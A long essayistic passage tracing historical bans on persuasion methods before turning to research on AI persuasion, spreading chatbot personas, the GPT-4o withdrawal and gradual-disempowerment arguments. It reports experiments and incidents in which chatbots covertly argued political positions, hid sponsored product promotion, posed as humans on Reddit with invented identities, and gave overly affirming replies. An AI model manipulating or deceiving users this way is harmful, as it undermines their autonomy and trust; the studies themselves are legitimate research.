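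Permission did not lead to much printing either. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* counts only 24 books, in about 13,000 copies, printed in Istanbul between 1727 and 1800, whereas European printers had produced about 30,000 titles in their first fifty years. Many Ottoman readers seem to have been content with manuscripts. In the 1670s, an Istanbul bookseller could not sell a medical classic printed in Rome, although he charged much less for it than for handwritten copies. An eighteenth-century inventory in Florence listed 810 unsold copies of the same edition. The restriction may therefore explain only a small part of the delay.

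It also had gaps. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes tax receipts printed in Arabic script from carved blocks in the 1690s. The government may have ordered them, or forgers may have made them to cheat it.

### English press licensing

English governments restricted printing mainly to control what people printed. In 1557 Mary I gave the Stationers' Company, London's guild of printers and booksellers, a near-monopoly on printing and the right to search for illegal presses. A decree of 1586 confined presses to London, apart from one each at Oxford and Cambridge. The Licensing Act of 1662 was meant to reduce the number of master printers to 20. Like the Index, it also required books to be approved before publication. Bishops oversaw the licensing of books on theology, and a secretary of state oversaw the licensing of books on history and politics.

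England's limit on the number of presses applied equally to royalist sermons and republican pamphlets. But it made banned books easier to catch, because the government had only a few dozen workshops to watch and the printers' guild had reason to report illegal printers, who competed with its members. In 1663 Roger L'Estrange, the government's surveyor of the press, raided John Twyn's workshop and caught him printing a book that defended rebellion. The authorities executed Twyn the next year.

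Printers evaded the rules by working secretly or abroad. In 1588 and 1589 Puritans who mocked the bishops under the name Martin Marprelate moved a press between country houses to avoid searches. Others smuggled in books from Amsterdam or left the printer's name off the title page. Many harmless books also appeared without a licence, because nobody cared enough to stop them.

Licensing collapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the court that enforced it. Surviving publications rose from fewer than 1,000 in 1640 to about 4,000 in 1642, but England was sliding into civil war, which would have increased demand for news and argument under any rules. Licensing lapsed for good in 1695, at a calmer time. Three new London newspapers appeared that year, though war with France had also increased demand for news. The lapse more clearly explains why printers soon opened shops in provincial towns, since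 the law had directly prevented them from working there.

Members of the House of Commons who opposed renewing the act objected more to how it worked than to its limits on free speech. They complained about the guild's monopoly, searches of private houses and the act's failure to define the "offensive" books it banned. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that laws aimed at a new technology tend to entrench established firms and soon become outdated. The history of the Stationers' Company supports the first claim, since the state had given the company both a monopoly and the job of policing its rivals. After 1695 the government still prosecuted authors and printers for seditious libel, and from 1712 it taxed newspapers.

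### Tobacco advertising

Tobacco advertising bans are the best-studied of these rules. They aim to reduce smoking, which can be measured, and different countries adopted them at different times. They are also easier to enforce than a ban on heresy spoken in private, because advertisements have to be seen to work, which makes them visible to regulators too.

*Tobacco Advertising* (Saffer and Chaloupka, 1999) compared 22 wealthy countries from 1970 to 1992. It adjusted for cigarette prices, income, unemployment, lasting differences between countries, and changes that affected all of them in the same year. A comprehensive set of advertising bans reduced tobacco consumption by 6.3 percent, while a limited set did little or nothing. Saffer and Chaloupka expected little effect from an American legal settlement that removed outdoor cigarette advertisements, because companies could still advertise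 elsewhere.

*The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption* (Saffer, 2003) explains that partial advertising bans are weak because companies move their budgets into the media that remain legal. But each extra dollar spent in the same medium persuades fewer people than the last, so the same budget has less effect as more media are banned.

Suppose a tobacco company spends $10 million on advertising in each of five media. In any medium, the first $10 million wins 10,000 smokers, the second 4,000, the third 1,000, and any further spending none. With all five media open, the company gains 50,000 smokers. If the government bans its ads in one medium, the company moves that money to another and still gains 44,000. If the government bans them in four, the company gains 15,000. Banning them in the fifth prevents those 15,000 as well, compared with the 6,000 prevented by the first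 ban.

The World Health Organization grades bans on tobacco advertising partly by how many forms of advertising they cover. According to *Global smoking-related deaths averted due to MPOWER policies*, a country that bans advertisements only on national television, radio and in print gets the third of five grades. The top grade requires a ban on all direct and indirect advertising, including sponsorship. Tobacco companies have looked for kinds of promotion that the law doesn't cover. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* lists Formula 1 sponsorship, internet promotions and payments to shops for displaying cigarettes prominently. The largest tobacco companies still spent $8.2 billion on advertising in the United States in 2019.

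Later studies disagree about how well the bans work. A meta-analysis, *The Effect of Cigarette Advertising Bans on Consumption* (2008), found no significant effect. That would be compatible with Saffer and Chaloupka's result if it pooled many weak bans with a few strong ones. *Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence*, by Saad, Cheng and colleagues (2025), reviewed 16 studies. It found that people covered by bans had 20 percent lower odds of smoking and a 37 percent lower risk of starting, according to BMJ Group (2025). In a country where 25 percent of adults smoke, 20 percent lower odds would mean that about 21 percent do.

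These estimates may partly reflect other policies. *Placing smoking prevalence in the context of tobacco control measures in Europe* found that countries with stronger advertising bans had lower smoking rates, but these countries also tend to do more to help people quit. Governments may also find it easier to pass a ban once smoking has become unpopular. I think comprehensive advertising bans probably reduce smoking modestly.

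A ban can also remove the other side's advertisements. From 1967, American broadcasters that ran cigarette commercials had to give free time to anti-smoking messages. When Congress took cigarette commercials off the air in January 1971, most of the free messages disappeared too, and cigarette consumption per person rose for the next few years.

Tobacco rules only partly restrict a way of persuading, because they also depend on the message. They forbid companies to promote smoking but let health agencies use the same billboards to discourage it. Most people accept this because smoking kills, but a government that treated a political opinion the same way would be censoring it.

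### Political advertising on British television

Britain has banned paid political advertising on television since commercial channels began in 1955, and the ban also covers radio. The Communications Act 2003 defines "political" broadly enough to include advertisements by parties and campaign groups whose aims are mainly political, and any advertisement meant to influence public opinion on a controversial matter. Parties get free broadcasts instead. Industry bodies check most advertisements before they air, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine broadcasters that break the rules.

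The British ban is meant to stop rich people and organizations from buying more influence than others. Some evidence suggests that they could. Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti compared neighbouring American counties in different television markets and reported in 2018 that a candidate who ran more advertisements than an opponent won a larger share of the vote, though overall turnout did not change. Nobody has measured how much the ban alters elections, because it covers the whole country and Britain also limits what parties may spend.

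The ban reached the European Court of Human Rights after Animal Defenders International, a campaign group, tried to show a commercial in 2005. The commercial showed a girl chained in an animal's cage, then a chimpanzee in the same position. The body that checked commercials refused to clear it because the group's aims were political. British courts upheld the refusal, and in April 2013 the European Court agreed by nine votes to eight.

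The majority noted that Parliament had examined the ban carefully and that the group could still use newspapers, posters, the internet and ordinary programmes. It also accepted that case-by-case exceptions would invite abuse, since a wealthy donor could fund many small groups with similar messages. The dissenting judges thought a total ban on political advertising went too far when it silenced a group that posed no threat to elections. In 2008 the court had ruled against Norway for fining a broadcaster that showed advertisements by a small pensioners' party, so its ruling for Britain did not settle whether other countries' bans were lawful.

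Campaigners have since moved much of their advertising online. Britain's Electoral Commission reported in 2018 that the digital share of campaigners' declared advertising spending rose from 0.3 percent in 2011 to 42.8 percent in 2017. The ban still keeps political commercials off television, but campaigners can now show short films to millions of voters online.

The rule treats the main parties alike, but not all speakers. An airline may advertise cheap flights, but a climate group may not buy a commercial asking viewers to support a tax on flights. In 2005 Ofcom ruled that commercials by Make Poverty History, a coalition of charities, were political. In 2018 the supermarket chain Iceland could not get clearance for a Christmas commercial about palm oil and orangutans, because the film came from Greenpeace. People watched it millions of times online, and much of its publicity came from the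 refusal.

### Subliminal advertising

In September 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had secretly advertised to cinema audiences in New Jersey by flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. He claimed that popcorn sales rose by about 58 percent and Coca-Cola sales by 18 percent over six weeks.

Vicary never published his data, and in 1962 he admitted that he had collected too little to mean anything. Others could not reproduce his result. In 1958 Canada's public broadcaster flashed "Phone now" 352 times during a television programme, and calls did not increase. When the broadcaster asked viewers to guess the message, many wrote that they had felt hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about his popcorn claim.

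By then the story had frightened people into making rules. American broadcasters and the British advertising industry banned subliminal advertising in the late 1950s, and several countries later passed laws against it. The European Union has prohibited subliminal techniques in television advertising since 1989, and its AI Act also uses the word "subliminal". In the United States, after a toy commercial flashed the words "Get it", the Federal Communications Commission declared in 1974 that such techniques were contrary to the public interest.

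Hidden messages can have a small effect in a laboratory. In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Johan Karremans and two colleagues flashed an iced tea brand's name at students, which made them more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty. Nobody has shown that the technique could sell much in a cinema or win an election. The bans have therefore probably changed very little, although advertisers appear to have mostly obeyed them. Advertisers lose little by giving up a method that barely works, and they can still use celebrities, music and jokes.

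Regulators have rarely had to decide a difficult case about subliminal advertising. In 2000 a Republican television commercial about prescription drugs showed the word "RATS" for a thirtieth of a second, as part of the word "bureaucrats". The party's advertising consultant denied that this was deliberate. The Federal Communications Commission asked the stations that aired it for an explanation and took no further action.

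The wording of these rules could matter more if somebody invented a hidden technique that worked. British law forbids broadcasters from influencing people's minds "without their being aware, or fully aware, of what has occurred". This clearly covers a word flashed on screen for a thirtieth of a second. Read literally, it could also cover background music that makes a car seem more exciting, since few viewers are fully aware of how music affects them. Regulators have avoided this problem by applying the rule narrowly.

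### Which rules were easiest to enforce?

| Rule | Whom officials had to watch | Clarity of the definition | Main substitutes | Neutral between viewpoints? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman limits on Arabic type | A few presses, and importers | Clear | Manuscripts, imports | In form, but mainly limited Muslim texts |
| English licensing | A few dozen workshops | Clear for presses, vague for content | Secret and foreign presses | No |
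| Tobacco advertising bans | A few large companies, and many shops | Clear for advertisements, less so for sponsorship | Any promotion left legal | No |
| British political advertising ban | Licensed broadcasters | Disputed at the edges | Online advertising, print, posters | Between parties, mostly |
| Subliminal advertising rules | Broadcasters and advertisers | Clear for flashed words, vague beyond them | All ordinary advertising | Yes |

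Each of these rules was easier to enforce because there were few firms to supervise. A television station cannot hide its broadcasts, and it can lose its licence. Printing was easier to hide, which is one reason English officials relied on the guild's help. The number of firms can also change while the law stays the same. Britain's broadcasting rule once covered almost every way of showing a campaign film to a mass audience, but now anyone with a website can publish one.

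Clear definitions made bans easier to enforce but also easier to get around while still complying. A printer who could not use Arabic type could set Arabic words in Hebrew letters, and a cigarette company that could not buy a television commercial could sponsor a racing car. Lawmakers can close such gaps by defining the technique more broadly, as tobacco regulators did when they banned indirect advertising. That works for tobacco because officials can usually tell whether something promotes cigarettes. With political advertising, someone has to judge the message of a film about orangutans to decide whether it is political.

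Persuaders lost the least from the rule on subliminal advertising, which was also the most neutral rule in the table. The bans on tobacco and political advertising took away methods that people were willing to pay for, so companies and campaigns had good reason to look for gaps or challenge the rules in court. Vicary's invention never had customers like that, so the lack of conflict over subliminal rules is weak evidence that a ban on an effective technique would be as easy to enforce.

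## How much can AI change what people believe?

Subliminal advertising was easy to ban partly because it barely worked. AI chatbots are much more persuasive. In experiments, a single conversation of about ten minutes with a chatbot changes people's political opinions more than professional campaigners can, though most of the change fades within months. Opinions hardly change when a chatbot adds similar arguments while people are using it for everyday tasks.

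### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models, and rated it again. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants moved about 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation. Conversations shifted opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word message written by the same model. Among some participants contacted a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

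The experiments also measured what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another.

| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Training with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising reply, in open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Picking the most promising reply, in leading commercial models | 0.6 |
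| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed mainly in their post-training, the further training that shapes how a base model behaves. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that the second model predicted would be most persuasive. This made a small open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

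Personal information added less than one point to AI's persuasive effect in every test, although many people worry that AI will tailor arguments to each person's weaknesses. A rule against using personal data would therefore have removed little of the persuasion in these experiments.

Factual claims mattered more. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Telling the model to reframe the issue in moral terms, or to ask questions and share stories as some canvassers do, worked less well than just telling it to be persuasive.

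Many of the claims were false. Fact-checking software rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate, but only 62 percent of those made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o when instructed to use facts. The most persuasive combination of methods moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate. But the false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

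### AI against debaters and fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models against skilled persuaders who could win cash prizes. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours.

| Persuader | Average change in opinion (points) |
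|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 to 14 |

The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI only tied with the coached debaters.

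AI was also better at getting people to give away money. In a separate test, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence.

These effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, mostly about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which can't be distinguished from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. Still, a change that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants trying to please the researchers.

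### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these people had agreed to discuss an issue with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion by a chatbot that people used mostly for other things. They built an assistant with web search, voice chat and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

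In the first group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant for the same eight weeks, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income. The researchers paid all participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

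Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. On a proposal to pay people $1,500 a month, covert persuasion changed support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation changed it by 21. The 1-point change could be zero, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7. These percentages count people who switched sides, so they aren't comparable with the points on Hackenburg's 0-to-100 scale.

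The covert arguments failed partly because few people received them. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to the app for all three groups, but 40 percent of the covert group still never saw a mention. If we adjust for this, the effect on people who received an argument roughly doubles.

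| Group | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to covert persuasion | 0.034 |
| Those who received at least one argument (estimate) | 0.068 |
| The same estimate, for people who had an opening for the topic in the last day | 0.14 |
| One open conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 |

Timing probably explains some of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, when persuasion is usually strongest, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. The effect was larger among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic within the last day. This comparison is only suggestive, because those people weren't a random group.

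The covert arguments were also much weaker. A typical covert conversation contained about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Users whose earlier chats suggested many openings for the topic received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but the change in their opinions was no larger.

The assistant could persuade people when the researchers chose the subject. In an earlier week, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. Participants whose assistant had instructions to praise social media came to view it more favourably, by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

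### Do people notice?

A company that secretly tries to persuade its users also risks losing their trust. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and news outlets soon reported it. The assistant that Velez and colleagues built was far subtler, but its users still rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. But they didn't use it any less during the experiment, so a company might lose little business this way.

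People notice persuasion less when they are shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to receive, and secretly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people who used a search engine that listed these books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one, compared with 61.2 percent of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them.

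Warning people and labelling the sponsored books reduced the share who chose one only to 55.5 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was instructed to hide what it was doing, 40.7 percent chose a sponsored book, and only about 15 percent of users reported any bias. A company that hid its persuasion would sell fewer sponsored books, but still far more than a search engine would.

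Covert persuasion probably worked better here because everyone had come to choose a book and did so straight away. Few people have a settled opinion about a novel they have never heard of. The stakes were also low, since only about a third of participants preferred their book to a dollar. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, most of those who had kept a book still wanted it.

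From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the accounts' comments and found that 43 percent claimed a personal identity or experience, such as being a trauma counsellor. Moderators learned of the experiment only when the Zurich team told them after it had ended.

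Forum members gave the Zurich accounts some of the marks they award when a comment changes their mind. But we can't tell from the released comments how many people would have changed their minds after reading a human reply, so the comments are better evidence of how easily AI can pose as a person than of how well it persuades.

### Could AI shift the opinions of a whole network?

AI can also influence people by editing what they say to one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to write or improve social media posts based on human originals on 13 contested topics. They told the models to keep the original meaning, but the new posts tended to lean in particular directions, such as for gun control and against atheism.

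They then used a standard model of how opinions spread through a network. At each step, people form an opinion by combining the one they started with and the ones they see in other people's posts:

new opinion = stubbornness × starting opinion + (1 − stubbornness) × average opinion seen

Suppose everyone starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and an AI editor moves every post a tenth of the way towards 100. A person at 50 then appears to be at 55. If people give their own starting opinion a weight of 20 percent, the network eventually settles at about 64, because people adjust to the edited posts and the AI then edits their new posts too. At a weight of 50 percent, it settles just below 55. A small bias therefore grows much larger only if people are easily influenced by one another.

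In this model, starting opinions never change, so everyone in the example would drift back to 50 if the platform turned off the editor. The model shows how AI could hold public opinion away from where it would otherwise be, but it can't show whether AI would permanently change what people value. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran their simulations on real network data, but they didn't measure opinion change in any real population.

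A platform's instructions to its AI can also introduce a bias. The researchers tested the publicly released design of "Explain this post", a feature that lets X users ask Grok for context. The context Grok supplied agreed with anti-abortion posts more often than with posts supporting abortion rights. The researchers traced this to one of X's guidelines for Grok.

Sceptics can reply that people also hear from friends, newspapers and rival chatbots, so opposing messages should partly cancel out. This is plausible for elections, where both sides can buy the same AI. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying it could then gain power by deciding which positions it will argue for. Competition between chatbots also does less to correct a bias they share, and models from different companies often leaned the same way in the editing tests.

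### The AI personas that spread in 2025

In the spring of 2025, some ChatGPT users began to report that they had awakened a conscious being inside the chatbot. Adele Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts and described a common pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). The chatbot took on what Lopez called a "Spiral Persona", a character that wrote mystical texts about spirals, recursion and its own awareness. Users posted these texts, founded forums for them and campaigned for AI rights.

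Users also shared "seeds", short prompts that would bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, OpenAI's next model, and about half worked. In the spreading model's terms, each user was a carrier and each published seed could produce new carriers. The persuasion experiments, by contrast, measured whether a chatbot changed one person's mind but not whether that person then persuaded anyone else.

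Nobody appears to have designed this. Almost all of the cases Lopez found began with GPT-4o, and they became much more common in early April 2025, which Lopez suspects was due to an update OpenAI released on 27 March. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the updated version was 3.5 points more persuasive than its predecessor, though no one has shown that the same change in training caused both the extra persuasiveness and the rise in cases. On 10 April, OpenAI also let ChatGPT remember past conversations, and many users said this made their persona more lifelike.

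The number of people involved was probably small. In comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez reported 115 recorded cases and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and several tens of thousands. By Lopez's figure, 190 million people used ChatGPT each day, so even 20,000 cases would be about one in 10,000 daily users. The count would not include people who posted nothing.

Some users came to serious harm. One described months of grandiose delusions, little appetite and a feeling that the AI was connected directly to their brain. Lopez also found harmless cases, and said the effects ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. People with a mental illness, heavy users of cannabis or psychedelics, and people interested in mysticism seemed most likely to be affected, but Lopez had no comparison group.

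One commenter objected to calling the personas parasites. If users believe that a conscious being needs their help, posting on its behalf is an understandable act of kindness, even if the belief is false, just as Christians spread the Bible because they believe it. Lopez replied that a persona could still be parasitic if it harmed the user, whatever the user's motives. The objection matters for predicting which ideas will spread, because counting copied prompts doesn't explain why people found the personas believable. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, notes that Lopez's parasite language was mostly descriptive and asks what predictions would follow from it.

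### What happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested immediately, and the company restored the old model to paying customers within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #keep4o campaign to save it. About 27 percent expressed an attachment to the model as a companion or something similar. Other users had built their work around it or resented losing the choice, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

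The protests are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o had persuaded people to defend it. Customers often complain when a company takes away a product they like. But some of these users were grieving for what they saw as a friend, and their attachment gave them a reason to fight for the model even though nobody at OpenAI had planned it.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). With 190 million daily users, that would be 190,000 people. The company had also used the complaints to make its newer models warmer and more customizable.

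Users organized again, and some planned street protests at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Others tried to build their own versions of the model, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI also faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026).

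This time OpenAI didn't give in. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and recorded what happened to the model. On 17 February 2026, OpenAI also stopped offering software developers the version that tracked ChatGPT's. The newest fixed version still available to them dated from November 2024, before the March 2025 update. According to OpenAI, business customers kept GPT-4o in some customized chatbots until 3 April.

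The first withdrawal resembled a sudden ban, and the second a gradual one. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew a model that many people used every day and offered a replacement that some of them disliked. Before the second withdrawal, in February 2026, it gave two weeks' notice. Nearly everyone had already moved to newer models by then, so although the remaining users were angry, there were fewer of them.

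Withdrawing GPT-4o may also have slowed the spread of the personas. Lopez saw interest decline from August 2025, and some users returned to their old hobbies. But new cases still appeared, and GPT-4o was back within days. From September, ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive conversations, regardless of which one the user had chosen. Lopez wrote the post that same month, before the final withdrawal, so we can't use it to judge whether that withdrawal made a difference. Users had already learned to move their personas to other companies' models by saving descriptions of them.

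### Would small effects add up?

Some researchers fear a much larger change than any of these experiments could detect. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that gradual improvements in AI could weaken human influence over culture, along with the economy and the state. If people came to rely on AI for most of what they read, write and discuss, this could happen without a dramatic act of persuasion.

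The available data are compatible with both large and small long-term effects. Suppose someone has a persuasive conversation with an AI every ten months, always about the same issue and in the same direction. Each conversation moves them 12.9 points at first, of which 1.9 points remain after ten months, as in the 2026 experiments. If those 1.9 points are permanent and add up, the person will have moved about 23 points after ten years. If the effect instead keeps fading at the same rate, the total remaining just before each new conversation will never rise much above 2 points. No experiment has followed people for long enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

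There is little evidence so far that the effects of AI persuasion accumulate. Weekly surveys during the eight-week experiment detected no effect of covert persuasion that grew over time. But the assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. It also had to avoid suspicion, and the researchers changed only its instructions, without training it to persuade. A company could do more, including steering several related opinions at once, although that would give outside testers more chances to notice.

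The strongest reason to doubt the larger fears is that people may not give AI persuasion much attention. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves warned in 2025 that people might not choose to have long, demanding political conversations with AI outside a paid study. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, according to company figures cited by Velez and colleagues. The Beijing students who ignored free access to foreign news showed a similar lack of demand.

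But politics in a broader sense, including public policy and social issues, came up in about 5.75 percent of those conversations. People also ask chatbots about health, relationships and work, and answers that no one would call political may still affect their values. Most of the experiments tested one chosen opinion, so they could easily miss a slow change spread across many subjects. Researchers would also struggle to measure such a change once nearly everyone uses AI, because few comparable non-users would remain.

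## Who wants to restrict AI influence on belief, and what would the rules forbid?

Some researchers fear that AI will steer human culture in harmful directions, and a few have proposed rules to prevent this. Nobody appears to have drafted a general ban on optimizing AI systems to change what people believe. In Europe and the United States, existing laws mostly target deception, serious harm and chatbots that pass as human. A campaign could therefore train a chatbot to win support for a new tax, as long as the chatbot didn't deceive people.

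### The argument from cultural evolution

Much of the concern comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper arguing that people could lose control of culture without any AI seizing power. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote it, developed the cultural argument in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, which starts from the premise that culture evolves.

Kulveit then argues that an idea could not last if it was too harmful to people, because it needed people to carry it. Ebola spreads poorly because it kills many of its hosts quickly, while COVID left most of its hosts alive to infect others. Similarly, the Xhosa cattle-killing prophecy ruined the community that believed it, and it has no believers today. Harmful ideologies that last tend to do their harm to outsiders.

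AI could remove this limit. A virus that lives mainly in one species can be deadly to a second species that it only occasionally infects, because its survival doesn't depend on the second. Similarly, if AIs passed ideas mainly to one another, an idea could thrive among them even if it harmed people. AIs could also produce and test new ideas much faster than people could learn which ones were dangerous. Kulveit thinks ideas that persuade people to devote their resources to spreading them are more likely than mass self-destruction.

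An early and harmless example comes from 2024, when Google's AI repeated a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier and suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue. No community of cooks would have settled on that recipe, but people wrote both the joke and the article, and readers recognized the advice as absurd, so the human check still worked. *Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, argues more generally that intelligent machines change how culture varies, spreads and gets selected. For instance, players of the board game Go have adopted moves that AI programs discovered.

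The Xhosa case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Believers expected their ancestors to return, and when that didn't happen the prophecy would have lost credibility even if nobody had starved. One reader of the essay pointed out that the Xhosa survived and now number more than nine million. The same reader argued that, by Kulveit's reasoning, most of the world's ideas should have evolved to destroy the Xhosa, since they can spread without Xhosa believers, yet they haven't. Another reader replied that ideas which don't need a group should tend neither to preserve it nor to destroy it. The group would still lose the protection that Kulveit describes, but disaster would be less certain.

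Kulveit also thinks losing control of culture "will probably feel fine", because people's values would change along with everything else. This makes the argument hard to test. Someone from 1700 might think modern Europeans had gone mad about religion, while most modern Europeans think they have just changed their views. If people in 2100 approve of handing their wealth to AIs, an observer would need a standard other than their approval to call it a disaster.

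### Would people still choose their own culture?

Tom Davidson, a researcher known for work on how AI could help people stage coups, agrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that culture could change more freely once the economy no longer depends on human labour. But he argues that even if AIs supplied most culture, people would still decide what sold, as long as they had most of the money. He adds that people exploited by AI would visibly do badly and lose status, and that others would copy people who were flourishing.

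Kulveit replied that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. Kulveit wrote that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan have influenced what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. Davidson answered that ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced his power, which is the kind of correction Davidson expects. Davidson added that people would own the AIs that produced the culture.

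Another commenter compared the situation to the French court before the Revolution. Aristocrats read Voltaire, who mocked them, because hardly anyone who flattered them was as witty. AI could make witty writing easy to produce. Even if groups defending human interests paid for only 1 percent of what AIs wrote, their share might be about as entertaining as the rest, and readers could choose the version they preferred. Beijing students ignored free foreign news, which suggests that audiences resist material they don't want. But choosing what to read protects people only while they still prefer the version that serves their interests.

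Davidson's check also takes time. Medical researchers had strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, but smoking stayed glamorous for decades. If AI changed culture much faster than that, people might copy a harmful way of life before anyone could see how it turned out. But Davidson expects a gradual loss of influence to be manageable, because people would have time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help. Davidson roughly estimates that a future in which everyone loses power even though AIs do what people want is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

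*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions an assumption common in scenarios of gradual disempowerment, that AI progress continues without interruption while human institutions weaken. Progress could be interrupted because chip factories and power grids depend on some of the same institutions.

### The Cathars as an example of selection

David Duvenaud, another author of the 2025 paper, described the older check on culture in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Duvenaud said that groups with a bad enough culture used to become less competitive, and then either adopted a better one or lost out to a group that had it. Perhaps the most extreme example, Duvenaud said, was the Cathars, a sect that no longer exists and that believed in "no violence and no sex".

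A crusade and a century of inquisition wiped out the Cathars, not a lack of children. Only their ministers had to give up sex, as Catholic priests did, and ordinary believers married and raised families. Duvenaud's description could still cover this case, since it includes groups that a rival takes over. But then the process selected for armies and police, which gives little reason to think the surviving culture was better for the people living in it.

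If selection often worked this way, it gave less protection than the cultural-evolution argument suggests, so there is less to lose. In that case, people who worry about AI's effect on culture also can't assume that the old process would have produced good results without AI.

### Has anyone proposed a ban?

Duvenaud mentioned limiting AI optimization of culture when imagining a "slow zone" for humans, but did not draft a rule. Raymond Douglas, who wrote the 2025 paper with Kulveit and colleagues, published a long list of follow-up projects that May. The list includes measuring how much influence people have lost and studying how ideas spread among AIs, but no ban. Douglas thinks red tape against disempowerment is "basically doomed in the long term" but "pretty crucial in the short term", if someone can work out which barriers would be useful and practical.

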